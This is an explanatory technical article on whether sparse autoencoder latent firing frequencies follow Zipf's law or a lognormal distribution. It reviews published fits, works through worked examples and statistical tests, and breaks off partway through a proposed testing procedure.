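# Power-law firing frequencies in sparse autoencoder latents and how often concepts occur in text

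## What are latents, firing frequencies and power laws?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few components from a very large set. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because many of the components match something a person can name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or the Golden Gate Bridge. A few components are active on a large share of all text, but most of those in a big SAE are active on a few tokens in a hundred thousand or fewer. Plotting how often each component is active, from most to least frequent, gives a curve much like the one linguists have drawn for words since the early twentieth century.

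### How an SAE works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model holds a list of numbers called the activation vector. Each number corresponds to a neuron, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other, but the interference is tolerable when few features are active at once.

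An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and their version is typical. Call the activation vector x. The encoder computes one number for each unit i of the SAE:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a direction and cᵢ an offset, both learned. If the activation does not point far enough along eᵢ, the result is zero and the unit is silent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the units that are not silent, adding up their output directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant vector a:

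x̂ = a + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average over tokens:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) |dᵢ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the problem would have no useful answer, because with more units than dimensions there are endless ways to rebuild the same vector. The penalty favours those that use few units. It includes the factor |dᵢ| because training could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

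The penalty applies to the total strength of the active units, but researchers want to limit how many are active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) limits that number directly. Its TopK encoder keeps the k largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error (plus, in practice, a small extra term that revives unused units).

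### Latents, features and concepts

The vocabulary can be misleading because papers use different names for the units of an SAE. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues call them "features", while Gao and colleagues and several recent papers call them "latents". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), for instance, uses "feature" for what the language model operates on and "latent" for the direction that the SAE has learned. This usage is better because the two may differ. A concept, by contrast, is something in the text, such as a script, a person or a topic, and one can count it without looking inside any model.

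Arabic script shows why it helps to distinguish between a concept, a latent and a feature. In an SAE with 4,096 latents on a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that fires mostly on Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Most of the errors are weak activations. Only a quarter of the tokens are Arabic where the latent is barely active, compared with 98% where it is strongly active. The latent also misses some Arabic. In the sampled examples, it didn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different Arabic latent did. At least four latents respond to Arabic script. So the concept has a frequency of 0.13%, while this latent's frequency could be anything up to about 0.16% (0.13 divided by 0.81), depending on how much Arabic it misses. We can't tell from either number whether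 the model itself has one feature for Arabic or several.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the ideal as a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, and explains how an SAE can fall short of it. If there are too few latents, either some concepts have none or some latents must represent several unrelated concepts. If there are too many, some are unused. A concept can also have the wrong number of latents even when the total is about right. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent from a small one. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not fire on a common S word that has its own latent. Each of these problems changes how often a latent fires, even on the same text.

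### Firing frequency and L0

The firing frequency of a latent, written pᵢ, is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. Bricken and colleagues call this "feature density". A token that barely activates the latent counts as much as one that activates it strongly. L0 is the average number of latents active per token.

The two are tied by an identity that is easy to prove. Take a sample of N tokens and draw a grid with one row per token and one column per latent, with a tick wherever the latent is active. Counting the ticks row by row gives N × L0. Counting them column by column gives N × (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …). The ticks are the same, so

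p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … = L0.

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats the total number of activations as a budget to divide among tokens and latents. A TopK SAE fixes how many latents fire on each token. One could instead fix how many tokens each latent fires on, which means choosing the firing frequencies in advance. If the total is fixed, a latent that fires more often leaves fewer activations for the others.

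The identity also gives the mean firing frequency. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues has about 34 million latents, and fewer than 300 are active on a typical token, so the mean firing frequency is below 9 in a million.

That mean includes many latents that never fire. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it doesn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and live if it does. About 2% of the latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues use the same threshold. In some of their runs up to 90% of the latents died, but by initializing the encoder differently and adding the extra loss term they reduced the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Whether a very rare latent counts as dead or live depends partly on the size of the sample. A latent that fires on one token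 in 10 million has roughly a 37% chance of not firing during the test, and a higher chance if its firings come in bursts. Any count of live latents should therefore be reported with the sample used.

### Zipf's law

Word counts are the standard example of a very uneven list. In the text collection used in *Who's afraid of George Kingsley Zipf?*, "the" occurs almost 70,000 times and "of", the next most common word, just over 36,000 times, about half as often. Zipf's law extends this pattern to the whole list by making a word's frequency proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank. More generally, frequency is proportional to 1/r^s, where s is the rank exponent, and Zipf's law in the strict sense has s = 1. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −s. The fitted slope for the thousand most common words in that collection is −0.98.

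Benoit Mandelbrot proposed a modified form that fits word counts better over the full range:

frequency proportional to 1/(r + b)^s

*Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) reports that, for words, the exponent s is about 1 and the shift b is about 2.7. The shift flattens the top of the list and does almost nothing further down. With b = 2.7, the top word is 1.27 times as frequent as the second, instead of twice as frequent, but the word at rank 1,000 is still almost exactly twice as frequent as the word at rank 2,000. The shifted form is still an approximation. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes how, in collections of millions of books, the curve bends and falls faster among rare words.

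The shift matters more for latents than for words because many latents are active at once. Each position in a text holds one word, so word frequencies add up to 1, while latent frequencies add up to L0, which may be 100 or more. Even if the top latent fired on every token, the maximum possible, and the rest followed the unshifted law with s = 1, the frequencies of a million latents would add up to only 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about 14.4. An SAE with a million live latents and an L0 of 100 therefore cannot follow plain Zipf across all ranks. The head of its curve has to be flatter, and a shift is the simplest way to flatten it. Ayonrinde fitted the shifted form to SAEs on GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI model) and found s near 1 and b near 6.8, which is larger than the shift that fits word frequencies.

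### Three views of the same data

Papers on SAEs plot firing frequencies in different ways, and the exponent depends on the plot. The rank-frequency curve puts rank on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical one. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, points out that this curve is a cumulative count with its axes swapped. Exactly one word is at least as frequent as "the", exactly two are at least as frequent as "of", and in general the rank of an item is the number of items that are at least as frequent as it is. So the number of latents with frequency p or more follows from solving the law for r. If p = C/(r + b)^s, then

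number of latents at or above p = (C/p)^(1/s) − b,

which for small p is proportional to p^(−1/s).

SAE researchers most often look at a histogram of log frequency, with bins of equal width on the logarithmic scale. The number of latents in the bin from p to 10p is the count at or above p minus the count at or above 10p. The shift b cancels in the subtraction, leaving a number that is again proportional to p^(−1/s). *Models of Universal Power-Law Distributions* gives the general rule that the distribution over logarithms has the same exponent as the cumulative count. An ordinary histogram counts latents per unit of frequency instead of per unit of log frequency, and its exponent is steeper by one.

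| View | Slope on log axes | With s = 1 | With s = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency against rank | −s | −1 | −1.25 |
| Count of latents at or above p | −1/s | −1 | −0.8 |
| Histogram of log frequency | −1/s | −1 | −0.8 |
| Histogram per unit of frequency | −(1 + 1/s) | −2 | −1.8 |

Published exponents of 2 and 1 can thus describe the same SAE. A larger s makes the rank curve steeper but the log histogram shallower.

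On real data the views are no longer interchangeable, because each emphasises a different part of the list. With a million latents, the logarithmic rank axis covers six powers of ten, and the last of these, from rank 100,000 to rank 1,000,000, holds 90% of the latents in a sixth of the width. A rank curve can therefore look straight and still be a poor description of most of the dictionary. It also slopes downwards whatever the data are, because the latents are sorted by frequency. The log histogram can slope either way and shows the rare latents at full size, which makes it the harsher test. The choice of view also matters for words. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) treats three formulations of the law as separate hypotheses and fits each one to more than 30,000 books.

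### What s = 1 would look like

Suppose an SAE has 100,000 live latents and the latent at rank r fires on exactly 1/r of all tokens. Ten latents then have a frequency of 0.1 or more, a hundred have 0.01 or more, and so on down. Sorting them into tenfold bands gives this:

| Firing frequency | Latents in the band | Contribution to L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and above | 10 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 90 | 2.3 |
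| 0.001 to 0.01 | 900 | 2.3 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 9,000 | 2.3 |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 90,000 | 2.3 |

Below the top band, the number of latents grows tenfold with each tenfold drop in frequency. Each band contributes the same amount of activity, about 2.3 active latents per token, because ten times as many latents each fire a tenth as often. The 90,000 rarest latents together fire no more often than the 90 latents in the band from 0.01 to 0.1.

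In this SAE's log histogram, the number of latents grows tenfold with each band to the left, until the frequency reaches one in 100,000. The SAE has no rarer latents, so the histogram drops to zero there. It has no hump and no gentle slope on its left side. If a larger SAE followed the same law, its extra latents would all go in at the left edge and move the drop further left. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in their own runs, where larger SAEs had more latents and also rarer ones.

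*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that firing frequencies are close to a power law for latents in the middle of the frequency ranking but fall sharply below it for the rarest latents. This shortfall could come from the text, the language model, the training of the SAE, or a sample too small to catch rare firings.

### Two questions about the tail

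Latents may fire unevenly simply because they stand for concepts, and some concepts are more common in text than others. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, gives its artificial features Zipfian firing probabilities by default, on the grounds that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. But splitting, absorption and the sparsity penalty could also change how often latents fire, even if the model's own features matched the text perfectly. Finding out whether the tail of rare latents follows the frequency of concepts in the training text requires comparing the two concept by concept.

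The other question is about concepts that have no latent. An SAE has a finite number of latents, and its training loss is an average over tokens, so an error on a concept that occurs once in a million tokens gets a millionth of the weight. Bricken and colleagues suspected early on that rarer features are harder for an SAE to discover, and Templeton and colleagues report an apparently systematic relationship between a concept's frequency and the SAE size needed to resolve it. One can make this precise by asking which concepts have a dedicated latent (one whose main meaning is that specific concept) and at what frequency half of concepts have one. If such a cut-off frequency exists, it should be possible to find it and explain what determines it.

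## What shape do measured firing frequencies have?

Few researchers have fitted a curve to firing frequencies, and most of those did so while working on another problem, such as reducing the number of dead latents or building a search engine. Their results for text suggest a common general shape. On a log-log plot of frequency against rank, the curve is nearly flat for the most active latents, close to a straight line through the middle ranks, and steeply falling among the rarest. Estimates of the middle slope range from about half as steep as Zipf's law to slightly steeper.

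### The published fits

Ayonrinde reports the closest fit, for SAEs that Gao and colleagues released. The shifted form of Zipf's law had an R² (the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for) of 0.982 over the whole ranking and 0.996 over ranks 100 to 20,000. Ayonrinde suggests estimating the parameters by running an SAE over a large sample, such as 100 million tokens, counting how often each latent fires and fitting the curve to the sorted counts. For GPT-2 small, this gave an s of about 1.0 and a shift of about 6.8. Ayonrinde does not state the layer or width of the SAE behind the R² figures, but the curve drops off near rank 24,000, which would be consistent with an SAE with about 32,000 latents.

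Hans Peter and Anders Søgaard got a rougher fit on a larger model in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained three TopK SAEs on the second layer of Gemma-2-2b, an open model from Google, with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents and k set to 64, 128 and 256. They counted firings over 100,000 held-out tokens and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of frequency and rank. The exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20, with a slightly less steep line for the largest SAE, and R² was between 0.868 and 0.887. A straight line has no shift term to fit a flat head, so one would expect a lower score than Ayonrinde's. The fit was worse for mean squared activation, which also reflects how strongly a latent fires (R² from 0.741 to 0.857).

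The lowest exponents come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured the slope only between ranks 100 and 10,000. It was −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. They converted these slopes into a parameter α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for their model of how an SAE divides its latents among features. The conversion looks like a mistake, though it doesn't affect the measured slopes. In their model, frequency is proportional to rank to the power −(1 + α), so slopes shallower than −1 would make α negative.

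Two papers on search measured how often latents fire. An SAE can turn a document into a list of active latents, which a search engine can index as if they were words. BM25, the standard formula for scoring words, gives more weight to rare terms, so it matters that a few latents are common and most are rare. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on text retrievers, which are models that convert text into vectors for searching. They plotted the frequencies for one retriever over MS MARCO, a large collection of text used to test search systems, and called the curve Zipfian but "not a perfect fit", without giving an exponent. In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, Han, Park and Seo (2026) applied the idea of indexing latents to images and found exponents from 1.20 to 2.32 across seven datasets.

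| Source | Model and layer | SAE | Counted over | Ranks fitted | s | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde | GPT-2 small, layer not stated | TopK, width not stated | Tokens (100 million suggested) | All | about 1.0, shift 6.8 | 0.982 |
| Ayonrinde | Same | Same | Same | 100 to 20,000 | Same curve | 0.996 |
| Peter and Søgaard | Gemma-2-2b, layer 2 | TopK, 16,384 to 65,536 latents | 100,000 tokens | Not stated | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.868 to 0.887 |
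| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma 2, layer not stated | JumpReLU, about 16,000 latents | Not stated | 100 to 10,000 | 0.74 | Not given |
| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma 2, layer not stated | JumpReLU, about 32,000 latents | Not stated | 100 to 10,000 | 0.57 | Not given |
| Clavié and colleagues | Nomic text retriever, last layer | TopK, 32,768 latents, k = 16 | MS MARCO | No fit | Not given | Not given |
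| Han and colleagues | SigLIP2 image model, last layer | TopK, 18,432 latents, k = 16 | Images, seven datasets | Not stated | 1.20 to 2.32 | 0.917 to 0.973 |

### The head

Because firing frequencies add up to L0, most SAEs cannot follow Zipf's law at the top of the ranking. An example shows how much difference the shift makes. Take an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32. With no shift, the latent at rank r has frequency C/r for some constant C, so

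C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/32,768) = 32.

The sum in brackets is 10.97, which makes C about 2.9. But C is also the frequency of the top latent, and no latent can fire 2.9 times per token. The second latent would have the same problem, with a frequency of 1.46. With Ayonrinde's shift of 6.8 the condition becomes

C × (1/7.8 + 1/8.8 + … + 1/32,774.8) = 32.

Now the sum is 8.41 and C is 3.81. The top latent has frequency C/7.8, or about 0.49, so it fires on roughly half of all tokens.

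| Rank | Frequency, no shift | Frequency, shift of 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 (impossible) | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.46 (impossible) | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.0029 | 0.0038 |
| 32,768 | 0.000089 | 0.000116 |

The shift lowers the top 22 latents and raises all the others, by about 30% at high ranks.

A shift of 6.8 won't work for every SAE, however. The largest one that Peter and Søgaard trained has 65,536 latents and an L0 of 256. With s = 1 and a shift of 6.8, its top latent would have to fire 3.6 times per token, and the shift would need to be at least 33 to bring that below 1. Ayonrinde reports that similar parameters can work for SAEs of different widths, but that paper's procedure for assigning frequencies also caps the calculated frequencies at a maximum. The artificial frequencies in *SynthSAEBench* likewise lie between a chosen minimum and maximum.

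The few latents in the head account for much of the activity. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent "dense" if it fires on more than a tenth of tokens, and argues that such latents are not just a fault of training. In the worked example, with the shift, 31 of the 32,768 latents (less than 0.1%) are dense, and they contribute 6.3 of the 32 activations on an average token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found an even stronger concentration in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. A small fraction of transcoder latents correspond to single neurons of the language model, and in late layers these latents produce more than half of all activations. They may not be exactly the most frequent latents, so the result supports a concentrated head but doesn't measure its shape.

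### The middle and its slope

The exponent s determines whether common or rare latents contribute most of the activity. When s = 1, every tenfold band of frequency contributes the same amount. When s = 1.2, each band contributes about two thirds as much as the next higher band, so common latents account for most of the activity. When s = 0.74, each band contributes 2.2 times as much as the next higher band, and when s = 0.57, it contributes 5.7 times as much. If the lower Gemma Scope slope held over several bands, most of the activity in them would come from the rarest latents.

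The two Gemma Scope SAEs could have the same s of 1 as Ayonrinde's, but only if their heads are much flatter. A shift of 6.8 would lower the average slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 only from 1 to 0.99. With s = 1, it would take a shift of about 240 to lower the slope to 0.74, and about 670 to lower it to 0.57. One average slope isn't enough to determine whether the flattening in these SAEs reaches hundreds of ranks down or their exponent is below 1.

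Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of ranks. In a regression with one data point per latent, the rarer half of the latents supplies half of the points but covers only 0.3 of a power of ten on the rank axis. If Peter and Søgaard included all ranks, the drop at the end would have made their line steeper. Michaud and colleagues stopped at rank 10,000, which leaves out the rarest 39% of the smaller SAE and the rarest 69% of the larger one. Their two slopes therefore describe different portions of the two dictionaries, which could explain part of the difference between 0.74 and 0.57. That difference is in the same direction as Peter and Søgaard's finding that larger SAEs have less steep slopes, but they increased L0 along with the width, so width may not be the cause there either. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also limit activity in different ways, so I would not rank models or SAE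 types by their published exponents.

The unit of counting matters most for the search papers. If firings are scattered at random, a latent that fires on 5% of tokens will appear in 95% of 60-token passages, and one that fires on 0.05% of tokens will appear in 3% of them. The first is 100 times as frequent per token but only 32 times as frequent per passage, so counting by passage or by image flattens the top of the curve further. Clavié and colleagues describe a pronounced group of saturated latents at the top of their curve, followed by a shallower slope than the one for words in the same collection.

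The image study by Han and colleagues measures firing frequency less directly, as the share of images in which a latent is among the 16 with the largest total activation. The study divides each image into 729 patches and lets 16 latents fire on each patch, and about 3,100 different latents fire somewhere in an average image. Depending on the dataset, only 527 to 3,240 of the 18,432 latents are in the top 16 for any image. Han and colleagues conclude from the steep slopes that visual latents are more heavy-tailed than words, but keeping only 16 latents per image could account for some of the steepness.

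The same sum as before shows that the image curves must also flatten at the top of the ranking, even though straight lines fit them with an R² above 0.9. Each image activates 16 latents, so the frequencies must add up to 16. But if the top latent fired on every image and the rest followed an unshifted power law, the total would be at most about 4.6 for the shallowest exponent and 1.4 for the steepest.

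### The tail

Two of the fits on language models extend to the rarest latents, and both overestimate how often those latents fire. In Ayonrinde's data, the overestimate becomes considerable after rank 20,000. In the worked example with 32,768 latents, the ranks beyond 20,000 cover less than 5% of the logarithmic axis but include 39% of the latents. Even if these latents followed the fitted curve exactly, they would contribute only 1.9 of the 32 activations per token.

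Peter and Søgaard also found a sharp decline, though their sample of 100,000 tokens limits how much of it they could see. Their average latent fires about 390 times in the sample, which is enough to estimate its frequency. But a latent that fires on three tokens in a million has a 74% chance of never firing in the sample, and a frequency of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis.

Ayonrinde treats the shortfall as a fault to repair and calls the latents responsible "dying". A latent is dying if it is among the 25% that fire least and it fires less than 60% as often as the fitted curve predicts for its rank. In the worked example, the rarest quarter begins at rank 24,577. The curve predicts that the latent at rank 30,000 fires on 127 tokens in a million, so it would count as dying if it fired on fewer than 76. A latent that fires on 75 tokens in a million is still far from dead, since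 it would fire about 750 times in the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used to test for dead latents. A different fitted curve would pick out different latents as dying.

The proposed cause is a feedback loop in which a latent that fires rarely receives few training updates, so it improves less, becomes less useful and fires even more rarely. Ayonrinde's remedy is an extra loss term that trains dying latents to reconstruct whatever the SAE currently gets wrong. Training seems to affect where the drop begins. The frequencies fall away from the fitted curve at about rank 3,000 before training and at about rank 24,000 afterwards. This is compatible with a tail of undertrained latents, but also with frequencies that never followed a power law that far down.

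## Is a power law the right description of the tail?

The evidence for a power law in firing frequencies is that lines and curves fit the data well on logarithmic axes. This evidence is weak because other distributions can give almost the same rank-frequency curve. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of frequency follows a bell curve. It differs greatly from a power law only among the rarest latents, where published histograms of log frequency look more like a lognormal.

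### Why a high R² proves little

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, list several faults in the usual method of fitting a power law, which is to fit a straight line on log axes. One is that neighbouring points on a rank curve share most of their data, so the standard errors are far too small. They tested the method on 10,000 artificial values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. A line through the rank curve gave 2.4869 with a stated error of 0.0003, so the estimate was close but off by more than 40 standard errors. Lines through histograms of the same data gave 1.39 and 1.19. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also warns that straight-line fits on log axes can be "grossly erroneous".

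A more serious fault is that R² stays high even when the power law is wrong. If firing frequencies are exactly lognormal, a straight line fitted to log frequency against log rank, with one point per latent, has an R² of about 0.82, however widely the log frequencies are spread. Fitting only ranks 100 to 20,000 of 32,768 raises this to about 0.96. Peter and Søgaard got 0.868 to 0.887 for their SAEs, only a little above the 0.82 for lognormal data. Ayonrinde got 0.996 over the middle ranks, which is stronger evidence for a power law, though the fitted curve also had an adjustable shift.

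An example shows how close the two shapes can be. The SAE from the earlier worked example has 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, so the mean frequency of its latents is 32/32,768, or 0.00098. If those frequencies are lognormal with a standard deviation of 2 in the natural logarithm (a value chosen for illustration), their median is the mean times e⁻², or 0.00013.

| Rank | Zipf with a shift of 6.8 | Lognormal |
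|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.0038 | 0.0056 |
| 10,000 | 0.00038 | 0.00037 |
| 20,000 | 0.00019 | 0.000075 |
| 30,000 | 0.00013 | 0.0000084 |

Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequencies fall about a hundredfold and the two columns differ by at most about 55%. At rank 30,000 the columns differ by a factor of 15. A single lognormal has a flat head, a fairly straight middle and a steep tail, so these features don't need separate explanations.

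The head of the distribution doesn't show which curve is right either. Gao and colleagues found that the three densest latents in various SAEs on GPT-2 small fire on about 40%, 35% and 30% of tokens. The shifted Zipf curve gives 49%, 43% and 39%, and the lognormal gives 40%, 29% and 23%.

### How to test for a power law

Clauset and colleagues propose a four-step procedure. For an SAE, the data would be the number of times, x, that each latent fires in a sample of text. If the rank exponent is s, the number of latents that fire exactly x times is proportional to x^(−α), where α = 1 + 1/s.

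1. Estimate α by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed counts most probable. For counts at or above a lower limit m, a good approximation when m is at least 6 is α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / (m − ½)), where n is the number of latents at or above the limit.
2. Choose m. For each candidate, fit the power law and find the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance). Keep the candidate with the smallest gap.
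3. Check the fit. Generate artificial data from the fitted law, refit each artificial set and measure its gap in the same way. The p-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger gap than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less, and recommend about 2,500 artificial sets for a p-value accurate to 0.01.
4. Compare the power law with its rivals. For each latent, take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two fitted distributions assign to its count, and add these up. A positive sum favours the power law, but only if it is too large to be a chance fluctuation.

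The power law should be compared with at least a lognormal and a truncated power law, x^(−α) multiplied by e^(−λx). The exponential factor reduces the number of very frequent items, so it can describe the flat head of a latent frequency curve. It has almost no effect on small counts, so it can't produce a shortage of rare latents.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that others had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the third step. The fourth step excluded the lognormal for only one of the 24, a data set on which the power law had already failed. They found the power law truly convincing only for the word counts in *Moby Dick*, with an α of 1.95 (an s of about 1.05). Even there, the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive.

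The standard test fits a power law only to values at or above a lower limit, so an SAE could pass because of its most frequent latents while most of its dictionary followed some other distribution. In *Moby Dick*, the best limit was seven occurrences, which only 2,958 of the 18,855 distinct words reach, so the successful fit covers 16% of the vocabulary. Statisticians use "tail" for the largest values, and the procedure discards small ones because power laws often fail there, but the dispute about latents concerns those small values.

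The same choice of limit explains much of the difficulty in telling a power law from a lognormal. Clauset and colleagues think no test is likely to separate the two over realistic ranges without an extremely large data set. But in the table above, the curves are far apart in the last third of the ranking. If the fit includes those latents and the sample is big enough to count them, the two should be much easier to tell apart.

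Piantadosi raises a different problem. Researchers normally use the same text to measure an item's frequency and its rank. An item that happens to occur too often in the sample gets both a higher frequency and a better rank, so the errors are correlated and make the curve look smooth. Even items with identical true frequencies produce a falling curve. If 65,536 latents each fired independently at an average rate of 33 per 100,000 tokens, their sorted counts in a sample of 100,000 tokens would run from about 60 down to about 12.

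The remedy is to take the rank from one sample and the frequency from another. Piantadosi splits the occurrences of each word at random, so a word with 100 occurrences might contribute 62 to the frequency and 38 to the rank. For latents, it would be safer to assign whole documents to one sample or the other, since a latent may fire many times in one document and not at all in the next.

When Piantadosi did this for American English, the shifted Zipf curve still fitted well overall, but the errors rose and fell in a regular pattern, even among the 25 most common words. Piantadosi concludes that no simple formula is right for words and that testing formulas against each other is not fruitful. The same may be true of latents. With tens of thousands of them, a strict test would probably reject every simple curve, so the size and location of the errors matter more than the p-value. For example,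 a 15-fold error over the rarest tenth of a dictionary would matter even if neither curve were exact.

### The hump in the log histogram

Under a power law, a histogram of log firing frequency rises steadily towards the rarest latents and then stops. Published histograms often have a hump instead. Gao and colleagues report that the logarithm of firing frequency is approximately Gaussian. In one SAE, Bricken and colleagues found a peak near one in 100,000 and possibly a second near one in 1,000. That SAE also has a cluster of latents that almost never fire, near one in 10 million. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of these latents and consider the cluster an artefact of training, so one should remove it before fitting a distribution.

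A power law with positive s can fit only the right-hand side of a peak, because on the left side rarer bands hold fewer latents. A peak also means that latents have a typical frequency, with most of them within some factor of it. In the worked example, about 10% of the lognormal latents fire on fewer than one token in 100,000, while none of the Zipfian ones do. The rarer half of the dictionary contributes only 0.7 of the 32 activations per token under the lognormal, compared with 2.6 under the shifted Zipf curve.

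Ayonrinde's Zipf fit and the Gaussian description both concern SAEs trained by Gao and colleagues. Both can be roughly true because the curves agree closely in the middle. But the lognormal in the table has already dropped to 60% of the Zipf curve by rank 16,000, while Ayonrinde's data fall considerably below the power law only after rank 20,000. This would fit a lopsided distribution of log frequencies, with a long slope on the frequent side and a steeper one on the rare side.

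The hump moves to lower frequencies as SAEs get wider. Gao and colleagues found this when they increased the number of latents and kept k the same, and *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a collection of SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, reports the same shift. The shift doesn't help to identify the hump's shape, because quadrupling the number of latents at a fixed L0 cuts their mean frequency to a quarter, whatever distribution they follow.

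### What could make the tail so steep

A small sample can create a steep tail or the left side of a hump. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has about a 37% chance, (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, of never firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens. Frequency estimates for latents that fire only once or twice are very uncertain.

But sampling can't explain a large shortfall in the SAEs that Peter and Søgaard measured on 100,000 tokens. Their largest has 65,536 latents and an L0 of 256. Under Zipf's law,

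C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/65,536) = 256.

The sum in brackets is 11.67, so C is 21.9 and the rarest latent has a frequency of 21.9/65,536, or 0.00033. It should fire about 33 times in the sample, give or take six. This version of the law gives the most common latents impossible frequencies, above 1, but adding a shift large enough to fix this would raise the expected count for the rarest latent to about 51. Without a shift, an s of 1.2, the steepest slope that Peter and Søgaard fitted, would still give about 8. Bursts weaken the argument somewhat. If the rarest latent fired ten times in each document where it appeared, 33 expected firings would correspond to about three documents, and a sample would miss all such documents 3 or 4% of the time, so few latents should be silent even then.

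*Llama Scope* sets a training guideline that about 10% of latents may be silent over 100,000 tokens. If firing frequencies followed Zipf's law, the rarest latent in its narrower SAEs (32,768 latents, k = 50) would fire about 14 times in that sample, and practically none would be silent. If they followed a lognormal with a standard deviation of 2, about 6% would be silent. The guideline is a target and allows for some failed latents, but an SAE that just met it would have a much steeper tail than Zipf's law predicts.

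Undertrained latents could also cause the drop. If they do, further training on fresh text should move the drop towards the end of the ranking, and latents in the tail should fire more often and become easier to interpret. Ayonrinde's comparison of SAEs before and after training shows changes in this direction, but it can't show whether more training would remove the rest of the drop.

An SAE also has a limited number of latents. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, features beyond a certain rank get none. A sharp limit like this would cut the rank curve short but leave it straight, and the log histogram would end at its highest point. The limit would have to be gradual to produce a steep tail. If most features with a frequency of one in 10,000 had a latent, but only a few of those at one in 100,000 did, the number of latents per frequency band would rise, level off and fall, even if the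 features themselves followed a perfect power law.

Finally, the underlying concept frequencies may follow a different law. Word counts also bend away from a single power law, even though no SAE is involved. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible* describes a slope of about 1 for common words in the Gutenberg collection of books and a second slope, steeper than 2, for rare ones. *Rank Diversity of Languages* compared Zipf's law with four other models of word frequency and found systematic errors in all of them. If concepts behave like words, the tail of an SAE's firing frequencies should be steeper than Zipf's law even when training works perfectly.

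Artificial data could separate some of these causes. *SynthSAEBench* lets researchers set the true frequency of every feature, with Zipfian, linear, uniform random and constant options. If an SAE trained on Zipfian features still had a humped histogram after a long training run, with firings counted over a large sample, the hump would have to come from the SAE. But the benchmark can't show which law real features follow. It uses Zipf's law by default partly because of Ayonrinde's fit, so citing that default as evidence for the law would be circular.

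### A sound test for SAE latents

A test aimed at the rare latents would change the standard procedure in a few places:

1. Count firings on text that the SAE did not train on, using enough tokens to give the rarest latents of interest about 100 firings each. If firings are independent, the error is then about 10%. For the lognormal latent at rank 30,000 in the table, this takes about 12 million tokens.
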